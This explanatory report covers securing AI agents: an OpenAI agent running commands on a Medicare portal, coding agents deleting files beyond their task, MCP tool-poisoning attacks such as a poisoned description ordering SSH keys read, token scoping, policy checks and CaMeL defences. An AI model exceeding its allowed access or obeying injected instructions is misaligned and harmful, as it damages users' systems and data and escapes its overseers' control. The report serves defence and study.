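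Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questioned whether the agent had needed to break in. Archived code from the portal sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. But according to an email from OpenAI to the Australian government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file.

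According to OpenAI's email, this required no private account or password, so the public record does not support counting the incident as a case of a found credential. It fits an overextended task better. Guest access let visitors request statistics, and nothing suggests it entitled them to run instructions on the server. Whether the agent saw credentials once inside remains disputed. OpenAI reported no evidence of this in its email, but iTnews ran the headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote in late September.

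### How often do agents overstep on ordinary tasks?

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured unrequested actions when no attacker was involved. They counted an action as overeager if it changed something or read a sensitive file without the user's explicit or implicit authorisation. In one scenario, the agent had to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the live system's credentials. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five.

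The researchers first ran three scripted agents on each scenario, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They kept the 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish the task without overstepping and the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one did not. They then judged about 7,500 runs by applying fixed rules to the logs and to copies of the files made before and after each run. The table shows how often agents overstepped with the three models that all four products could use.

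| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Sonnet model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues, while the other products act more freely. They ran the agents with permission prompts turned off, so the figures don't apply to developers who read and approve each command. When people rechecked 50 of the runs, they confirmed only 76% of those the rules had flagged. The false alarms all came from one type of scenario, but they suggest some of the rates are too high.

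Agents overstepped less often when told what they could touch. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, the researchers ran Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating the limits of the user's consent. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. For GLM-4.6, the difference was 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where the wording, files and traps also varied. A clear statement of limits is easy to add, but the larger figures probably exaggerate its effect in everyday use.

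*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, found a higher rate of overeager behaviour, 19.51% of 10,000 runs, by searching for conditions that produced it. For each kind of scenario, the team's program kept a probability distribution for how often the agent overstepped. Three oversteps in four runs gave Beta(4, 2), which averages 67%, and none in four gave Beta(1, 5), which averages 17%. Before each round, the program drew a random value from every distribution and mostly ran the kinds of scenario with the highest values. It also added small nudges towards overreach to the prompts or files.

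This method, called Thompson sampling, finds failures efficiently, but as a result 19.51% is not the rate a user should expect. Rates for individual product-model pairs ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%. The product accounted for 56% of the variation, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

The two benchmarks rank the products' safety differently. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first, but OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest single rate in *SNARE*. The benchmarks used different models, and *SNARE* also counted files that an agent added without being asked, which may have affected some products more than others. A developer choosing between products can't rely on either ranking. Both studies tested coding agents with broad access to a computer, while the shop's assistant has only three tools and so has fewer ways to overstep.

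### Instructions in a tool's description

A tool can cause harm even if the agent never calls it, because the model reads every tool's description when the application connects. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of Invariant Labs described this attack, called tool poisoning, in 2025. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) then tested it on 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools.

For each test, the researchers added one poisoned tool to the model's list and gave the model a harmless request. The poisoned description contained a condition, a malicious action and a plausible reason for it. According to one poisoned description, a security check required the agent to read the user's private SSH key before any file operation. If the user then asked for a new file, the agent might first read the key with the server's own file-reading tool. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if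 the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool like that one.

The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 34.3%, and Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off was the least vulnerable at 5.1%. Wang and colleagues report 1,348 test cases, but their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

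Researchers concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this, since turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%, and the rate also rose for the other Qwen3 models. The evidence on size is weaker, since Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller 8b version. Some attacks on weak models may also have failed only because the models could not carry them out.

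Few models refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack, but the shop probably wouldn't want its assistant to call a stranger's tool either.

Small changes in wording could greatly affect an attack's success rate. When Wang and colleagues put a tag before the malicious instruction marking it as important, the success rate of one type of attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. Using a phrase that told the model to ignore its previous instructions instead raised the rate to 53.7%. The model may have learned to reject text with that particular tag, but not instructions in tool descriptions in general.

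The position of the text matters too. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from an older benchmark and moved them from tool results to tool descriptions. The instructions then succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases, probably because they lacked a condition for when to act. *MCP-ITP* (2026) cites this kind of drop as a reason to study tool poisoning separately from other prompt injection. A defence's success against hostile web pages may therefore be weak evidence that it will protect the shop from hostile tools.

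All the models in *MCPTox* date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages should not be applied to current ones. The benchmark recorded only the calls that models wrote and did not include the approval steps or fixed checks that a product might add.

The most successful attacks, which worked in 46.7% of cases, changed one of the tool's arguments but not the choice of tool. In one example, the user asks the agent to email a colleague, but the poisoned description of an unrelated tool contains an instruction to send all mail to another address for "secure routing". If the shop's assistant did this with an order confirmation, the log would show an email that the customer had asked for, sent with the right tool but to the wrong recipient.

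## How narrow can a token's permissions be made?

A broker keeps the payment key away from the agent, but the payment processor still carries out every request the key permits. To limit what a thief or a misled agent can do, the shop has to replace the key with tokens that permit less. The shop can narrow a token's permissions in six ways.

| Limit on | Broad token | Narrower token for order lookups |
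|---|---|---|
| Operation | Reads, changes and deletes orders | Only reads them |
| Resource | Every order since the shop opened | Orders from the last 90 days |
| Environment | The live shop and its test copy | The live shop |
| User | All customers | The customer in the chat |
| Audience | Every service that trusts the same issuer | The order system |
| Lifetime | Until somebody revokes it | 15 minutes |

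A tight limit in one row doesn't make up for a missing limit in another. For example, a Railway token limited to the live environment might still let its holder delete the live database.

Limiting which users a token covers is especially useful for a support assistant. If the assistant uses a token for the shop's account, the order system can't identify which customer is asking, so only the assistant prevents one customer from seeing another's orders. If it uses a token for the customer in the chat, the order system rejects requests for anyone else's orders. Using the customer's token is the same fix as for the confused compiler.

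### One administrator key or two tokens

Suppose the shop's order system also forwards refunds to the payment processor, and the assistant uses one administrator key for everything. The shop replaces that key with two tokens, one that allows the assistant to read orders and expires after 15 minutes, and another that allows it to issue refunds and expires after five.

| Credential | What a thief could do | What a mistaken agent could do |
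|---|---|---|
| Administrator key | Copy all customer records, refund any order, change prices and create more keys, until the shop revokes it | Any of the same, such as deleting real orders while clearing out duplicates |
| Order-reading token | Copy orders for up to 15 minutes | Show a customer somebody else's order |
| Refund token | Issue refunds for up to five minutes, but not read addresses or change prices | Refund the wrong order, or refund the right one twice |

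The refund token is still dangerous despite its short lifetime. Splitting the key helps mainly because the assistant rarely needs both tokens at once. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the assistant needs only the order-reading token. If the delivery notes contain an instruction to refund the order and the assistant tries to follow it, the order system rejects the request.

This protection fails if the agent can get a refund token just by requesting one, because instructions in the delivery notes could make it do that first. Something other than the model has to decide when to issue the token. For example, the shop's website could issue a token for a single order after the customer presses a "request a refund" button.

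### How an MCP client gets a token

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 uses OAuth to issue such tokens. Suppose the order system has a protected MCP server, and an employee connects the assistant to it:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a metadata file. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client reads the file to find the authorization server, then downloads that server's own metadata.
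3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID.
4. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the scopes, the address of the MCP server and the client's redirect address, where the answer should go.
5. The employee signs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a one-time code.
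6. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

The client sends the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter, for example `resource=https://mcp.orders.example`. The authorization server can then issue a token with that address as its audience. If somebody steals the token and presents it to the shop's email server, that server must reject it.

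Clients must send the `resource` parameter even to an authorization server that ignores it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that the parameter binds a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports it. Otherwise, the MCP server needs another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

The one-time code in step 5 needs protection too, because it passes through the browser. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random value, the verifier, and sends only a hash of it, a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse:

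`challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))`

In step 6, the client sends the verifier itself. The authorization server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. Somebody who intercepts the code can't exchange it for a token without the verifier. This method is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for it.

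### Checking who issued the token

An assistant may connect to dozens of MCP servers that use different authorization servers, and an attacker might control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending them an authorization code that a legitimate authorization server issued. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

MCP prevents this by checking the issuer, which is the authorization server's identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the metadata from step 2 if the issuer in it differs from the identifier used to find the file. The client records the issuer before opening the browser. When the code comes back, the client compares the recorded issuer with the one in the response and stops if they differ.

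The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this comparison as an addition in the July revision. Clients must make it whenever the response contains an issuer, but the revision only advises authorization servers to include one. A mix-up attack can therefore still succeed against an honest authorization server that omits the issuer. A later revision will probably make the issuer mandatory.

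The revision also clarifies that clients must store their own credentials under the name of the issuer that provided them. If an MCP server starts listing a different authorization server, the client must not reuse its old credentials there. Without this rule, a hostile MCP server could collect a client's secret by changing one line of its metadata. Clients must also keep access tokens from different authorization servers separate.

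### Servers that these rules do not cover

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone. Servers reached over HTTP should follow the OAuth rules if they support authorization. Local servers, which the assistant starts as programs on the user's computer, should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key in an environment variable or configuration file.

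Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many tools ask users for long-lived API keys because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth. The security company saw keys supplied through command-line arguments or environment variables in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the database program Postgres. This arrangement has no consent page or `resource` parameter, so the key's permissions can be only as narrow as the service's settings allow when the user creates it.

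### Why an MCP server must not pass a token on

Suppose the shop uses an MCP server that offers refund tools and calls the payment processor to issue the refunds. MCP forbids the server from accepting a token for the payment processor from the client and forwarding it unchanged. This practice, called token passthrough, would be the simplest design because the server's developer would not have to manage any tokens.

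The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. To call the payment processor, it obtains a separate token from the processor's authorization server. The client's token does not work at the processor, and the client never holds the processor's token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. A client with a token for the payment processor could call the processor directly, bypassing any refund cap or rate limit in the MCP server. The MCP server might be unable to read the forwarded token, so it couldn't tell its clients apart. The processor's logs could show the requests as coming from a source other than the MCP server, which would make a bad refund harder to trace. And someone with a stolen processor token could send requests through the MCP server, because the server wouldn't check where the token came from.

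Passthrough bypasses no limits on a server that only relays requests and has none. *Security Best Practices* says that such a server may need controls later, and that separate tokens make them easier to add. But with separate tokens, the MCP server stores a payment token for every shop that uses it, so a break-in there could affect all of them.

### How another client can use an old approval

Many MCP servers are proxies for an existing service. A proxy has its own clients, but it connects to the service as a single application with one fixed client ID. An attacker can exploit this shared identity if the service reuses earlier approvals.

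Suppose the shop's owner connects the assistant to the shop's mailbox through a proxy:

1. The mail provider asks the owner to approve the proxy. The owner agrees, and the provider saves a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives an address at the attacker's own site as the redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the owner a link that starts a new authorization for this client.
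4. The owner clicks it. The mail provider finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the consent page.
5. The provider sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a mail token. The proxy then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use the mailbox through the proxy.

The owner approved the proxy once, for the assistant, and was never asked to approve the attacker's client. The mail provider can't ask because it doesn't know the proxy has more than one client.

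Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes critical flaws that the company found in the remote MCP servers of several well-known organisations. The flaws let an attacker take over an account with one click. Obsidian traces them to a design in which a proxy issues tokens to many clients but uses one client ID for all of them with the service behind it.

Three checks in the proxy work together to stop the attack.

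Before the proxy sends the browser to the mail provider, it checks whether the user has approved this client. If not, it shows its own consent page with the client's name, the requested scopes and the redirect address. In the example, the owner would see an unfamiliar client and the attacker's address after clicking the link.

**Exact redirect matching.** The attacker might respond by combining the assistant's client ID, which the owner has already approved, with a different redirect address. The proxy must therefore compare each request's redirect address with the registered one, character by character. A looser rule, such as accepting any address that starts with the registered one, could let `https://assistant.example.attacker.net` pass as `https://assistant.example`. Exact matching wouldn't stop the original attack, because in that attack the registered address is the attacker's own.

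The attacker might also try to skip the proxy's consent page by sending the owner straight to the mail provider. To prevent this, the proxy generates a random, single-use `state` value for each authorization, stores it for the owner's browser and includes it in the request to the provider. When the browser returns with a code, the proxy accepts the code only if the `state` value that comes with it matches the stored one. The proxy then deletes the stored value, which should also expire soon, for example after 10 minutes.

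The proxy must not store the state value until the owner has approved the client. If it stored the value when the consent page loaded, an attacker could open the page in the owner's browser and then send the owner to the provider with a matching value. The check would succeed even though the owner never pressed "approve".

### How servers authenticate in practice

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix, provides the most widely cited figures. The study collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to read their README files, the introductions that developers write for users. About 53% of servers relied on long-lived API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Servers read 79% of the API keys from environment variables.

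The study describes these as results for over 5,200 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The language model also couldn't determine the credential type for 26.4% of servers. About 86% of the servers it could classify used long-lived credentials, so the 53% may be too low. Local MCP servers are supposed to get their credentials from environment variables, which makes the high share of environment variables less surprising.

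Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted running servers instead of reading their documentation. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, they searched two databases of internet-connected devices, sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidates and found 7,973 live servers. Winterford and colleagues earlier examined connections between Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, and other companies' products. These connections do not use MCP, but they show what the products supported in 2025.

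| Study | What it examined | Long-lived keys or passwords | OAuth | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files of open-source MCP servers | 53% | 8.5% | About 12% need no credentials |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live remote MCP servers | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Winterford and colleagues | Security Copilot plugins | 95% | 5% | None reported |

The difference between the 8.5% and 30% figures for OAuth reflects how the two studies were done, not a trend. Skverer's sample included many programs that run on a user's own computer, while Zhou and colleagues looked only at servers on the public internet, where OAuth is more useful. The studies also measured different connections: Skverer mostly counted the credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues tested what a client needs to reach the server.

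Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no credentials from callers but connect to internal systems with a stored token. Anyone who finds such a server can use the token's permissions, which may be broad, without stealing the token.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

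Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that it found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Part of the increase came from a scanner that had been running for only a few days. About 90 services listed tools with names such as `run_command`, and nine seemed to process payments. Censys never called the tools, so some may have required a login or been decoys.

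According to Censys, 89.4% of the services used the March 2025 version of the protocol. Zhou and colleagues note that MCP did not require audience checks until June 2025, so many of these servers may accept tokens meant for other services. But the figure may partly reflect how the scan worked, because under those versions a server replied with the version the client requested if the server supported it, and Censys treated the March version as the latest.

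### Does OAuth make a server safe?

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers (95.8%), let anyone register a client with any redirect address. In 72 servers (60.5%), the consent page didn't show the redirect address, so users had little chance of noticing if the authorization code would go to a stranger. Twenty-eight servers accepted a redirect address that didn't match the registered one.

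These rates don't apply to all MCP servers with OAuth. The researchers could test only servers with dynamic registration, which lets an unknown client register itself, and 46% of the OAuth servers offered it. They also excluded 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and these were probably better protected than the rest. The attack also needs a victim who clicks a link and, in most cases, approves the request.

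PKCE was optional or weak in 81 of the 119 servers. Zhou and colleagues found open registration in even more of them, though they say enforcing PKCE would remove the most common flaw in their data. Enforcing PKCE wouldn't stop an attacker who registers a client, because the attacker starts the authorization and so has the verifier.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecates dynamic registration. The MCP blog had already noted that dynamic registration lets strangers write to the authorization server's database, and that administrators may see hundreds of entries for a single application. MCP's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that a client without an existing registration use a web address as its ID. The address leads to a small file with the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. An attacker can't add an address to this file without control of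 the client's website. Older servers can keep dynamic registration for compatibility, so these problems will not disappear soon.

### When the service offers no narrower scope

The shop can't request a scope that the payment processor doesn't offer. If the processor has only one scope for all changes to payments, a token meant for refunds also allows new charges.

Winterford and colleagues found this problem in the remote MCP servers they assessed, where an agent received all the access of the user who connected it. With Atlassian's server, an administrator could not let agents edit pages in Confluence, a documentation system, while stopping them from changing tickets in Jira, a task tracker. The researchers, who work at Okta, recommend a proposed OAuth extension that would let a company set such rules centrally. Current and former Okta architects wrote the proposal. The assessment dates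 from June 2025, and Atlassian may have added finer controls since.

The shop can work around a coarse scope by putting its own MCP server in front of the payment processor. The server keeps the broad token and offers a single refund tool, which has its own narrow token. A thief who steals the narrow token can issue refunds but not charges. However, the broad token still exists on the server, and the arrangement is safe only if the server authenticates its callers.

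Scopes can also be broader than their names suggest. *Security Best Practices* warns against wildcard scopes such as `full-access`, and against changing what a scope permits without giving it a new version. If the processor later added bank transfers to an existing `payments` scope, the shop's token would gain a permission that nobody at the shop had approved.

### When users approve everything

OAuth relies on the user to reject excessive requests. But the consent page appears when the user is trying to get something done, and refusing usually means the connection doesn't work. The user also may not know whether looking up an order requires `orders:read` alone or `customers:read` as well. Some users do give up and decline, though, when the list of permissions is long.

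Even careful users can't always tell which program is asking for permission. A client on the user's computer usually receives its authorization code at `localhost`, an address that refers to the computer itself. The file at a client's web address proves who controls the website, but not which program is listening at `localhost`. A malicious program could therefore use a well-known application's ID, and the consent page would show the familiar name. Authorization servers must display the host name of the redirect address, but this would be `localhost` for both the real and the malicious program. The servers should therefore show an extra warning, which helps only if the user reads it.

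An administrator can make some of these decisions in advance. The shop could let employees connect only approved clients, and could disable the refund scope for all of those clients so that a hurried employee can't approve it by mistake.

### When nobody knows what the task will need

An order lookup always needs the same permission, but an assistant asked to "sort out this complaint" may need to read orders, check emails or issue a refund. If the shop grants all three permissions at the start, the token is too broad for most complaints, but with only one the assistant may be unable to finish the task.

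Under MCP, a client starts with a token that has few scopes and requests more when a call fails. If the assistant tries to issue a refund with a token that can only read orders, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope. The client then opens the consent page again, and the user can approve or decline. The user has a better chance of judging this request than one made at the first connection, because it is tied to a specific action.

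This works less well when no user is present to approve the additional scope. The shop's support assistant acts for the shop, and the customer in the chat has no authority to approve refunds. MCP lets a client that acts on its own behalf either request the additional scope or stop. If the authorization server grants every such request automatically, the small initial token gives little protection.

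Tokens also tend to gain permissions over time. When a client requests a new scope, it should request all its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. An assistant that has issued one refund therefore has a token for both reading and refunding, and it can still issue refunds while it reads the next customer's delivery notes. The shop can avoid this by using a separate connection for refunds and discarding that connection's token after each refund.

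The first token may not be narrow either. If the server's refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. According to MCP's rules, this is because a general-purpose client doesn't know which scopes a particular service needs, and the user can still decide. The list should contain only basic scopes, but *Security Best Practices* names publishing all of a server's scopes as a common mistake. One server's mistake can lead many clients to request full access to it.

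A scope such as `refunds:create` usually describes a type of action, not the reason for it. Even a token limited to one refund on one order would allow a refund prompted by instructions in the delivery notes as well as one the customer had requested. *Security Best Practices* therefore also calls it a mistake to treat a token's scopes as sufficient permission for a call. The server still has to apply its own rules, for example by checking that the parcel is lost and that the amount matches the payment.

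## What should check each call before it runs?

A token that permits refunds doesn't show whether the customer wanted this refund or whether the amount is right. A rule in the shop's system prompt against refunding more than the customer paid might not stop the assistant from doing so, just as PocketOS's written safety rules didn't stop its agent.

The shop therefore needs a check that the model can't skip. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting this check between the agent and its tools, outside the code of both.

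### A policy for refunds

A policy check handles each proposed call in four steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts the call. The agent must have no other route to the tool.
2. The check gathers the facts it needs. It takes the customer's identity from the login session and the payment details from the order system.
3. It compares the call with fixed rules. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path, structure and volume of a request, as well as whose data it concerns and what the user is entitled to do.
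4. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person, and logs the decision.

The shop's policy for its refund tool could look like this:

```
check_refund(call, session):
    if call.method is not POST: refuse
    if call.url is not "https://payments.example/refunds": refuse
    order = order_system.find(call.order_id)
    if order is missing: refuse
    if order.customer is not session.customer: refuse
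    if call.amount <= 0: refuse
    if order.refunded + call.amount > order.paid: refuse
    if order.refunded + call.amount > 50.00: hold for approval
    allow
```

Suppose the customer in the chat paid 32.00 for order 4417 and has had no refund.

| Proposed call | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 32.00 on order 4417 | The order is the customer's, and the amount equals the payment | Allow |
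| Refund 32.00 on order 4418 | The order belongs to somebody else | Refuse |
| Refund 320.00 on order 4417 | The amount is ten times the payment | Refuse |

If the same customer had paid 180.00 for a chair, the check would hold a full refund until an employee approved or rejected it. The policy adds earlier refunds to the new amount so that the assistant can't avoid approval by splitting 180.00 into four refunds of 45.00. The shop also has to record each refund before it checks the next one, or two simultaneous calls could both pass.

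The check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. AWS distinguishes between a customer's status, which comes from a signed identity token, and an order quantity, which the model writes into the call. But one of AWS's example rules, which blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, reads that date from the tool's arguments. A misled model could write a later date and pass the check, unless other software checked the date.

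AWS writes these rules in Cedar, a language that refuses any call unless a rule permits it and lets a prohibition override every permission. Cedar has no loops, so software can analyse a set of rules mathematically and find mistakes that a reviewer might miss. In one of AWS's examples, a rule withholds bulk discounts from limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis reports that the new rule is more permissive, but it doesn't show whether the shop wanted that.

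Even a correct rule allows some unwanted refunds. For example, this policy would allow a refund of order 4417 prompted only by its delivery notes. The shop could add a line requiring that the parcel was lost or that the customer clicked the refund button. The model can't fake either condition if the check reads it from the shop's own records.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A check can catch some harmful calls only by comparing them with earlier ones. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes rules that depend on a session's history. One allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour, which stops the agent from paying an account number it made up. The rule wouldn't help if an attacker could get the agent to look up the attacker's account first.

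Another example allows one transfer per approval, but the "approval" is a balance lookup, which the agent can make itself. The shop should instead use an event that the agent can't produce, such as an employee's click. Two transfers sent almost together might also share one approval, because AWS records a result shortly after the call completes. Callers choose their own session identifiers and can clear the history by starting a new session. This matters most for limits on the number or total value of actions.

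### Tracking where an argument came from

The refund policy can compare an amount with the shop's records, but often no record shows where an email should go or what it should contain. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (2025), instead tracks where each value came from. It divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request and never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.

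Suppose an employee asks the assistant to tell the customer on order 4417 that the parcel will be late. The privileged model might write this program:

```
order = look_up_order("4417")
address = quarantined_model("Find the customer's email address", order)
send_email(address, "Your parcel will be late.")
```

An instruction in the delivery notes to refund the order has no effect, because the program has no refund step and the quarantined model can't add one. But the notes could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's email address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, the shop could forbid emails to any address that came from free text.

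CaMeL does not cover every source of hostile text. The privileged model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could still change the program. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, but the shop can't trust a customer who requests a refund on someone else's order. And if the program issues a refund whenever the notes report damage, whoever writes the notes decides whether the shop pays, so the shop would still need its refund policy.

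### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They configured no policy functions, so their results cover only the separation between the program and untrusted data. They adapted AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

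On 112 harmless tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL improved security mostly for older models. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. Without CaMeL, the success rate was already only 1.5% on Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5, so there was little left to prevent. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. With a strong model, the main reason to use CaMeL is therefore to stop attacks that this benchmark doesn't include.

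Tasks fail partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. A request such as "sort out this complaint" is especially hard because the right next step depends on text that the privileged model can't read.

Policy functions can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

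### Successors to CaMeL

Giving each agent its own CaMeL does not protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. They hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinator copied the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, passes such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. It reduced the attack success rate to zero and lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench.

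Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the mark, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. The researchers built an agent called Randori, using label rules that they proved sound with a proof checker. On the banking tasks, Randori completed about as many as CaMeL did with its policy functions turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

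CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. If the shop required approval before every large refund, CaMeLoT could reject a program without that step before the assistant looked up any orders. It then returns the path that broke the rule to the privileged model, which can revise the program. To keep the analysis manageable, CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

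### How often people approve without reading

Kenney and colleagues would require a person's approval for transfers, deletions, publication, permission changes, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls. For the shop, that could mean requiring approval for large refunds and mass emails, but not for order lookups or ordinary replies. If an assistant asks for approval of every call, people soon start clicking "yes" out of habit.

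Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure is weak evidence on its own because most commands are harmless.

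Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Such choices can outlast the session. For example, Claude Code's "don't ask again" files have contained passwords.

Anthropic published its study to explain why auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user, was becoming the default. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so asking them as well would have added little. But a classifier predicts whether an action is dangerous, unlike the shop's refund policy, which applies a fixed rule. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, the classifier still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes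 changes to live systems.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans also give users more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Still, deciding once on a whole plan interrupts an employee less than deciding on 20 steps separately.

### What an approval screen must show

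*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Users may not be able to tell from that line what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

Checking the exact command isn't always enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the only sign of a problem is in an earlier step.

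The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
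| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

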